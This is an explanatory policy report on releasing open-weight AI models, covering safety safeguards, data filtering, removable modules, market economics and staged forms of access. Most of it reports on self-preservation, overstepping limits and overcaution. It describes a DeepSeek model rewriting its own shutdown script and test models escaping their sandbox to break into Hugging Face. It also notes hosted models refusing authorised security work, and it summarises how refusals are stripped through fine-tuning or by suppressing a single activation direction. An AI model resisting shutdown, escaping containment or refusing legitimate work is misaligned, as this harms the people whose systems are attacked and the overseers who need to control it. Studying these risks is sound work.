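The lag also limits what a developer achieves by withholding weights. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in five months, withholding delays open access to that capability by about five months. The delay is valuable if defenders use it, as the argument for waiting requires, but regulators who treated it as permanent would overstate the benefit of their rule.

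Judging each release only by its marginal risk can let the total danger grow, because each developer in a sequence can truthfully say that its model adds no material risk to that of existing ones. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published the weights of its model Inkling after tests suggested that this was true of Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives as one reason that models at least as strong in dangerous fields were already available for download. In June 2026 the best open-weight model stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones, and by November another could match Mythos 5 on better-protected networks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the baseline for such comparisons keeps changing.

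A regulator could set a danger threshold in advance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes that an open-weight model should count as crossing such a threshold at a lower measured ability than a closed one. A closed model can be judged as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring, but an open-weight model has to be judged by what a well-funded person could get it to do after modifying it.

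### Why refusals do not last

Publishing a model's weights removes the provider's filters, monitoring and control over accounts. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which people with the weights can undo cheaply. Thinking Machines concludes that nobody should treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues point to thousands of altered models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed every safeguard, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

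Many open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares how 52 models responded to dangerous questions about biology. The most cautious model refused almost all of the questions, while the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally and Kimi K3.1 Pro never did.

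AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it announced a safeguard other than refusals: it had reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks. The model still matched Mythos 5. It might have scored higher without the reduction, but outsiders can't measure the difference without an unreduced version.

### Filtering the training data

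A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Thinking Machines explains why this might work for biology. Much of what a weapon-maker would need is specific findings, such as the conditions under which a procedure succeeds. A model learns these from particular documents and may be unable to work them out by general reasoning. If the developer removes those documents from the training data, the model never learns the findings, so later training can't uncover them. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to separate out, since attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

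Thinking Machines sees early promise in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues built a multi-stage filter to remove text about dangerous biology from a very large training dataset. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full dataset. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

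O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, added after a model's main training, had mostly failed within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. Filtering can still be undone, but doing so is harder and requires the attacker to collect the missing material.

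The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found this when they included the missing facts with the question, much as a search tool would. Filtering therefore helps more when the information is hard to find. The test models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, at 2.8 trillion according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026). A model of that size might be able to infer some of what the filter removed.

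Filtering has worked less well in models trained on genetic sequences than in those trained on ordinary text. The developers of one genetic model, Evo 2, left data on certain viruses out of its training as a precaution. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that under some conditions people could recover abilities this was meant to prevent, and that the unaltered model already had traces of them. The study covered only one model and a few families of viruses, so it does not show that filtering always fails in such models.

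### Removable modules

Filtering also makes the finished model useless for legitimate work on the missing subject. A developer who wants a full version for vaccine researchers and a filtered one for everyone else has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), for getting both from one training run. The company AE Studio carried out the work with Anthropic.

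GRAM adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training on such texts updates the module more often than the general weights, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. Deleting the module after training removes that knowledge. During ordinary training, GRAM also occasionally switches modules on at random so that the model works well with or without them.

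In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. They compared GRAM with five separately filtered models. Deleting modules removed knowledge almost as well as never training on it, and the model performed nearly as well on general text as one trained on everything. The removal also withstood hostile fine-tuning, whereas a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model failed this test because it had only hidden the knowledge.

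Roland and colleagues repeated the test at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those without the virology module fell further behind complete models of the same size. But even without the module, larger models retained more virology knowledge than smaller ones. Deleting a module from a very large model might therefore leave more dangerous knowledge than a small unfiltered model has.

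When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did, because unlabelled virology texts still mostly changed the virology module. This advantage could matter in practice, since nobody can label every document in a huge collection correctly and a filter lets through any sensitive document that isn't labelled.

GRAM could let a developer publish a model's weights without its dangerous modules and offer the complete version to vetted users on the developer's own servers. No one has yet done this with a leading model. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any of its products and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, which any chatbot must do.

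### Who gains from wide access?

Even without lasting safeguards, publishing weights could reduce danger overall if it helped defenders more than attackers. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, took roughly this position in a July 2026 open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength to detect and rehearse attacks. They also argue that open weights let many outsiders look for faults. The signatories concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but deny that closed models are inherently safe, since these can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

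Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied a few days later. He agreed with much of the letter and wrote that his company, which sells access to closed models, had never sought a ban on open ones. But he thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he worried most about biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, he wrote, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. He wanted tests before release to settle the question.

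Some evidence supports the letter. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of a US government contest to find and fix software flaws used a model they had fine-tuned for the job. The company adds that researchers needed direct access to open weights to discover how shallow refusals are.

Recorded misuse also shows that keeping a model closed does not make it safe. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that attackers had used its closed model Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the operations in an espionage campaign. But such records don't reliably show which kind of model criminals prefer, because a provider can notice abuse on its own servers and report it. If the same attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, there might have been no disclosure. A shortage of known attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence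 that such attacks are rare.

The letter argues that defenders need strong models, which developers can sometimes provide without publishing the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their systems first. Such an arrangement helps defenders without also helping attackers, but it leaves out anyone the company did not choose. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have to wait for an open-weight model, which attackers get on the same day. AISI's figures suggest that attackers would not need much money. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 to run.

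Amodei is right that a biological attack could spread much faster than a vaccine programme. The models that worry him also speed up the design of vaccines, tests and disease surveillance, but vaccines would still need clinical trials and factories. But his scenario assumes that a future model could guide an attacker through the laboratory work as well as the theory, and SecureBio's tests did not find that ability in current models. People who expect laboratory work to remain difficult have reason to keep publishing weights for now, while those who expect automation to make it easy soon have reason to stop before that happens, because models already published would remain available.

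In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that an American ban on open-weight models would increase the danger because people abroad would keep downloading Chinese models with weaker safeguards. He wants the United States to develop open-weight models without dangerous abilities and share the methods with China. His proposal depends on filtering or modules working in models hundreds of times larger than those in the published experiments.

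## What do openness and restriction do to competition?

A regulator who withholds a model's weights has to weigh the loss to users, much of which is economic. Open weights let several companies sell access to the same model, which pushes its price down. They also let a business adapt a model and run it on its own machines, which makes the business less dependent on a handful of suppliers. There is good evidence that open-weight models are cheap, and weaker evidence that they force the makers of closed models to charge less.

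### How open weights lower prices

Only the developer of a closed model and its licensed partners can sell access to it, and they need not compete on price. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was sold through five channels, all at the same price, but 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. None had to buy the weights, so each could undercut the others until the price came close to the cost of computing.

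Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to the model they choose, from May to September 2025. Open-weight models cost $0.23 per million tokens on average and closed models $1.86, although the open ones scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. Open-weight models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and could have other causes, such as differences in model size.

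Closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue estimate that users worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open-weight model was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They extrapolated that figure from a marketplace with less than 1% of total sales, and they acknowledge that it gives no value to any reason for choosing a model other than price and benchmark scores. Nagle works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

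A second calculation by Nagle and Yue is more useful for judging restrictions. If open-weight models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, those users would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year. The amount is small because few people used open-weight models in mid-2025 and some closed models were also cheap. The calculation assumes that closed models' prices would stay the same, so users would pay even more if developers raised those prices once the free alternatives were gone.

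### Usage has shifted faster than spending

Since then, open-weight models have taken a much larger share of usage on the platforms that publish data, and a smaller but growing share of spending. The later figures below come from *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) by Vercel, a cloud company that runs a service similar to OpenRouter.

| Platform and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
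|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |

Vercel counts only four Chinese developers as open-weight, so its open-weight figures leave out American models such as gpt-oss. The change has been greater on OpenRouter, where Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) also found that use of those models grew nearly fortyfold over the same period. They lost share because total use grew faster.

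Much of the growth went to Chinese models. In July 2026, American companies on OpenRouter sent them about 58% of their tokens, three times the share in January, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. In the week ending 22 November, six of the nine most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that these are not global market shares, because OpenRouter's figures exclude purchases made directly from developers, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves.

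In Vercel's data, the average price per token fell 13.6% in July because customers moved work to cheaper models, including cheap closed ones, not because developers cut their list prices. If customers had kept June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about the same. Anthropic still took 65% of spending, although its tokens cost 4.4 times the average of everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June. Vercel values every request at list price, so these figures don't reflect private discounts.

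Open-weight models therefore put the most pressure on closed models in routine work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) likewise finds that open-weight models offer the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models achieve the highest scores. The two compete directly to some extent. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that their shares rise and fall with relative price and ability. But *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that a model priced 10% lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. That result compares different models, so it doesn't show the effect of one developer cutting its price.

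Taboga explains that closed models still earn high revenue because most customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. They also want software that lets the model use tools, access to current information, fast and reliable servers, and a supplier they can sue. Moving to another supplier takes work, although the savings can justify it. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. The effort of switching cannot fully explain Anthropic's premium on Vercel, where changing models takes one line of code. Some customers evidently think the expensive model does hard tasks better than its benchmark scores suggest, which is a reason to doubt that the whole $24.8 billion is a saving.

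Free software had a similar effect on the software industry from the 1990s. Free operating systems and web servers took revenue from companies that sold competing products, but they also made it cheaper to build on the internet, which increased demand for databases, hosting and support. Microsoft, once hostile to the free operating system Linux, now sells access to it on its cloud. Taboga expects open weights to move profits around the AI industry in the same way, without eliminating them. The newsletter Interconnects predicts a small group of very valuable closed developers alongside a larger open-model economy in which many companies share the profits.

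### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 dispute

The political argument reached a critical point when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. An earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, had alarmed investors in January 2025 because it cost $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, half OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to answer the same questions, so Taboga compares the cost of running one standard set of tests. The tests cost $2,437 for Kimi K3, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six models he compared.

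Taboga reads R1 as a sign that AI might need fewer chips, and Kimi K3 as a sign that the leading companies had another credible competitor. Share prices fit this reading. The chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% after R1 but only 4.6% around the release of Kimi K3. The largest losses in July 2026 were at Zhipu AI (35%) and MiniMax (17%), two Chinese developers that sold similar models and little else. Other news moved markets on the same days, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so it is impossible to say how much of the July losses Kimi K3 caused.

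Within days, American news outlets reported that officials were considering limits on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could impose sanctions on foreign developers that were "stealing from our great companies". He meant distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technology writer Mike Masnick doubted that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, because Fable 5 had been available for so short a time (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). In February, Anthropic had alleged more broadly that Chinese companies had extracted abilities from Claude through roughly 16 million exchanges, and it attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3.

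The industry's open letter in defence of open weights followed on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, sees it as an attempt to prevent such limits. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after publication, but Anthropic did not. Besides making claims about safety, Microsoft and the other signatories argued that open weights let a business use a cheap specialised model for most tasks and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. They also argued that open weights create competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application developers as well as among model developers. The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing and to avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying.

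In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Amodei also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The economic argument for a crackdown is that, if distillation works well, open-weight developers are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", as Artzi puts it in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Closed developers might then invest less in research, leaving less for anyone to copy.

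Taboga suggests that distillation works less well for long tasks, because a model that imitates another learns what to do in the situations its teacher encountered but not how to recover from its own mistakes. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. Developers can also hide the reasoning that would help a copier most. Taboga considers the value of distillation an open question, since a copied model may still do well on the short tests that buyers look at.

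### What each side stands to gain

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics warn that scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports the charge and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models. Anthropic has the most obvious interest, since it has published no open-weight models and offers no very cheap model. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models but also publish smaller open-weight ones.

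The letter's signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia and AMD can sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq sell access to open-weight models that other companies paid to train. Companies that build applications want to pay less for models, which are a major input. Vercel, whose data show rising use of open weights, also signed. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers on which customers run open-weight models, but Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot, which did not sign, was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

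These interests are a reason to check the evidence, but they do not show which side is right. A company that profits from closed models may be right that a particular model is dangerous to publish. Open-weight developers may also have motives beyond immediate profit. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs, and conclude that developers publish models largely for longer-term reasons.

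### A model of openness rules

Governments can restrict openness, but they can also encourage it, for instance by exempting open models from some regulatory duties. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use game theory to study how developers respond to such exemptions. Their game has four steps and two players: a "generalist", which has built a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which can fine-tune it for a particular field.

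1. A regulator sets a threshold, θ, for how open a model must be to earn the exemption, and a penalty, p, for a model that falls short. The penalty represents the cost of the duties from which open models are exempt.
2. The generalist and the specialist bargain over how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). Values just above 0 represent a closed commercial model.
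4. The specialist decides how much to spend on improving it.

Openness reduces the generalist's income from selling access and adds the cost of documenting and releasing the model. In return, the generalist gains reputation and passes the cost of running the model to its users. For the specialist, a more open model is cheaper to improve but more expensive to run.

The generalist keeps the model closed if the penalty is too small:

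p < θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁]

Here α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning and α₁ is its performance after. δ is the generalist's share of revenue, ε is its reputational gain, and c is the cost of running the model. The right-hand side is what the generalist would lose by opening the model just enough to qualify. This loss increases with the threshold. If δ exceeds ε + c, it also increases with the model's performance, because a better model earns more when closed. A penalty that leads the developer of a weak model to open it may therefore have no effect on the developer of a strong one.

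In one example with a weak base model (α₀ = 0.1) and no rule, the generalist keeps the model almost entirely closed and the specialist barely improves it. A suitable threshold and penalty make both players better off, because the generalist opens the model partway and the specialist improves it enough to increase the revenue they share. The penalty also changes their bargain to give the generalist a larger share, without which it would not choose to open the model this far.

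With a stronger model (α₀ = 1), the generalist already earns well from closed access. A rule can still make the generalist open the model, and the specialist then improves it further, but the specialist gains at the generalist's expense. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed. Both players lose, and the model becomes no more open. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the generalist withdraws the model from the market. Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust the threshold and penalty as models improve.

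The game generally counts openness and higher performance as benefits and leaves out the danger of misuse. It also reduces openness to a single number, although publishing weights and publishing training data have different effects. The most important limitation is that the game has only one generalist, so no developer opens a model to take customers from a rival. In the game, a strong enough model usually stays closed. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 even though it was close to the frontier, which suggests that rivalry or longer-term goals can outweigh the lost sales. The game is more useful for explaining why one penalty will not suit every developer than for predicting who will publish a frontier model.

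### Do ex-ante rules protect incumbents?

Ex-ante rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors by imposing fixed costs. Suppose a required set of safety tests costs every developer $3 million. For Moonshot, which had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, that would be 1% of a year's revenue. For a company a tenth of its size, it would be 10%. A rule that delays every release by a month would also hurt a company with one product and little cash more than a company with several products already on sale.

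Close relations with government may also give large companies an advantage. In August 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that developers could give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The public did not know which models qualified or which "trusted partners" would get early access. Thierer called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

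A voluntary framework can affect competition without forbidding anything. Open-weight models appear to have been outside this one, and people disagreed about whom that helped. It could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles, but customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Some open-weight companies did not know whether they could submit their models.

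The usual reply to the capture argument is that lawmakers can exempt small developers. They can apply a duty only above a compute threshold, or only to companies with large revenues, so that it doesn't affect university laboratories or new start-ups. Developers near the frontier already spend so much on training that safety tests would add relatively little to their costs. A company's support for stricter rules also doesn't prove capture. Axios reports that Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill with independent tests every six months and penalties for violations, while OpenAI backed one without those requirements. Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter requirements itself, although it could afford them more easily than a small rival.

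Thresholds address the objection about fixed costs better than the one about access to government. Officials could address the latter by publishing the criteria and testing every developer on the same terms. Thresholds also do little for small companies that build on other people's models. A start-up with ten employees could be exempt from every duty and still lose the model it depends on if the law stopped a large developer from publishing weights. A rule that required tests but allowed publication afterwards would harm such companies less than a ban on publication, provided that the tests were quick and the criteria clear.

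### Models that no supplier can switch off

Some buyers want open weights even when a hosted model is better or no more expensive. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists reasons such as being able to inspect and modify a model, keep data private and control how it runs. With open weights, a bank can process customer records without sending them to another company, and a ministry can keep using the same model if the supplier closes or falls out with the ministry's government. People often call this independence sovereignty.

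Claude Fable 5 is a recent example of the risk to customers. Vercel reports that the model returned on 1 July 2026 after a three-week export-control suspension. Daily use soon recovered, but nine in ten teams using it in July had not used it before. A customer with a copy of an open-weight model could have kept running it through a similar order, although doing so might have become illegal.

A country that holds the weights still needs chips, electricity and engineers. Almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from chips made by one company in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Large open-weight models are also hard to run. Even Moonshot had to stop accepting new Kimi subscribers for a time because it lacked computing capacity. A country that has today's model also has no guarantee that the developer will publish the next one.

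The best open-weight models available to most countries come from China, so using them reduces dependence on American suppliers but may create dependence on Chinese ones. Australia banned DeepSeek products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic restricted them in its state administration that July. In the United States, the proposed No Adversarial AI Act would bar federal agencies from using AI from countries it defines as adversaries, with some exceptions. Congress had not passed it by August 2026.

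Taboga argues that such rules should distinguish a Chinese company's online service from Chinese weights run on a domestic computer. The online service sends users' data to a company that Chinese law can compel to cooperate with the state. A local copy need not send data to the developer, but it may still have hidden flaws or give politically censored answers, so it needs independent testing. A ban on both would protect sensitive data, but it would also take cheap models away from businesses that have no such data, and researchers would lose access too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

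## What lies between a closed model and a free download?

A bank that runs its own copy of a model and a customer who types into a chatbot may be using identical weights, but the developer can cut off only the customer at any moment. Several other forms of access lie between these two. The table lists six forms in order of how much control the developer gives up.

| Form of access | What users can do | What the provider can still see or end |
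|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners | Send requests to a model that the public cannot use | Sees all requests and can close any account |
| Monitored hosted access | Send requests within the provider's filters and limits | Sees all requests and can close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a private version on the provider's machines | Sees training data and requests, and can shut the version down |
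| Supervised inspection | Study and alter the weights in an environment the provider controls | Sees the experiments and can stop them |
| Approved download | Run and alter a copy under a licence | Knows who received a copy, but can end only the licence |
| Unrestricted download | Run, alter and share copies | Sees nothing and can end nothing |

At every level of access up to and including supervised inspection, the weights stay on machines that the provider controls, so the provider can revoke access. The provider cannot undo a download, even if only a few people receive the weights.

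A provider can decide who gets access to a model separately from what they get. A trusted partner may use a version that refuses fewer requests than the public one, even though the provider monitors that partner more closely.

### Where the idea came from

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps, deciding each one based on what it learned from the last. An early example was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI feared people would use to mass-produce deceptive writing. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, larger versions over the following months, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

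Every public version of GPT-2 was a free download, so the stages differed only in the size of the model. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) shifted attention to the form of access. He argued that developers should let people use a model through controlled interactions, without handing over the software. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, arranged the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open.

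By 2024 American officials were considering both ideas as possible law. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* is part of a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It describes a requirement to release models in stages and a structured access regime that would determine who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other products. One commenter, Anthony Barrett, told the agency that developers should withhold weights until a period of controlled access had passed without substantial harm. Such schemes cover only large models, and NTIA points out that people make sexual abuse images with open models well below the size its report covers.

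### Access that the provider can end

Thinking Machines compares access for trusted partners to the way security researchers report a software flaw, where the manufacturer gets time to fix it privately before anyone publishes the details. Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, worked this way. The arrangement can fail if someone steals a partner's login or an employee shares it, though a provider with only a few partners has a fair chance of noticing.

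A provider that serves the general public has to rely on automatic filters and much lighter identity checks, which resellers can defeat. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports a warning from China's Ministry of State Security about grey-market platforms that relay developers' requests to foreign models. The ministry was worried about the developers' data, but relays also prevent the provider from knowing who is behind each request, because it sees only the relay's account. If it closes the account, the relay can open another.

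Filters fail to stop some people from tricking a hosted model into giving dangerous help, and they block others from getting help with legitimate work. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that hosted models regularly refuse authorised security work, such as reproducing an attack on a system that the tester has written permission to assess.

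Mishcon de Reya also describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some models with their refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but the commercial models its defenders were using restricted the skills they needed. The law firm takes this as evidence against relying on closed models. The incident shows that a model can cause harm before its developer gives anyone access. It is weaker evidence about publishing weights, since attackers could also have used a published model with its refusals removed.

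Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change how a model behaves without receiving its weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker. The customer supplies the training data, the formula that scores the model's errors and the program that controls the training. The company keeps the weights on its servers and can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Thinking Machines accepts that a malicious customer could do more harm with fine-tuning than with ordinary requests, but less than with downloaded weights.

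Screening the training data would not catch every problem, because even harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. A careful provider would therefore also test each customer's version. The customer may lose that version if the provider closes the account or retires the original model.

Supervised inspection, or white-box access, lets researchers study how a model works by recording its internal activity, or by changing its weights and observing the effect. This has been useful in research on open weights, where researchers found that suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity could remove its refusals, and that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Thinking Machines wants vetted safety researchers to have the same access to models before their weights are public, and compares such work to crash-testing cars.

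The main danger of supervised inspection is that someone copies the weights. Size offers some protection. M4, a new model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, has 2.74 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file would take up about 2.7 terabytes, and a provider can limit outgoing traffic to far less. But researchers have to be able to take their results away, and instructions for removing the model's refusals might fit on one page. The provider also decides whom to admit and which experiments to permit, which is a conflict of interest if the results may embarrass it.

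Özcan and colleagues suggest a more restrictive version for academic work, a software enclosure in which researchers can experiment with a model without directly handling its weights. This lowers the risk that the weights are stolen but also rules out some of the experiments that make white-box access valuable.

### Downloads for approved users

An approved user who downloads a model can run it without sending data to anyone, alter it and keep it indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose allowing such downloads for frontier models that exceed a danger threshold but have clear scientific value. Only researchers with verified credentials would receive a copy, and they would have to meet security standards. The proposal borrows from dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, both of which check researchers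 before giving them access to sensitive records.

This arrangement gets weaker as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of letting a copy leak, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and more than 99% with 500. Meta offered its first Llama models to approved researchers in February 2023, and within two weeks someone had posted the weights online.

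After a leak, the provider can sue whoever broke the licence if it can identify them. It has little recourse against people who never agreed to the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

Technical protections might eventually make approved downloads safer. A hidden mark in each copy could show which recipient leaked it, and encryption might prevent anyone without a key from modifying the model. Özcan and colleagues regard such methods as immature. Tracing leaks would deter careless recipients but would not recover the leaked copies.

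An unrestricted download leaves the provider without even a list of recipients. It also removes the provider's filters, so a model that is safe enough to host may not be safe enough to publish. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters active and 40% of the time without them. About a week later, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights.

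### Moving one model through the stages

In July 2026, Thinking Machines proposed a staged path in which a single model can move through these forms of access. Defenders get access first, so that they can find weaknesses and repair their systems. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model to build tools that detect attacks, and vetted researchers can inspect it. The public gets monitored access before any release of weights, so the company can see how people misuse the model while it can still intervene.

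The company's rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A model need not reach the last step, and one that is too dangerous to publish today may become acceptable once defences have improved. Deciding in stages allows for this, which is an advantage over a single decision on launch day. It also makes use of the option value of waiting, because each stage produces information that a locked-up model would not.

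Thinking Machines has not yet defined the most difficult parts of its scheme: what evidence would justify the next step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes should halt progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. Until it does, two developers could follow the same path and make opposite decisions about the same model. The company has promised a more detailed framework. It also has a commercial interest in the scheme because it sells hosted fine-tuning.

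The pace of a staged release is also hard to set. The company wants the stages to move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to remain relevant. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, another developer may publish an equally capable model before a year-long staged release ends, but six weeks may not give hospitals and small companies enough time to repair their systems.

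Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, based on how dangerous they are. Most would remain free to download. A frontier model above the danger threshold would go to verified researchers or into an enclosure, and the developer would pay for the staff, monitoring and computers this requires. They also suggest that developers who care about openness could help people use existing open-weight models instead of always publishing stronger ones.

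They acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. People who value open weights mainly as a check on concentrated power will find this hard to accept, since the withheld models would be the most powerful ones. Tiering therefore narrows the disagreement about openness to a small number of models.

### Selling one model in two versions

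Developers can also offer different versions of one model to different groups at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products that use the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

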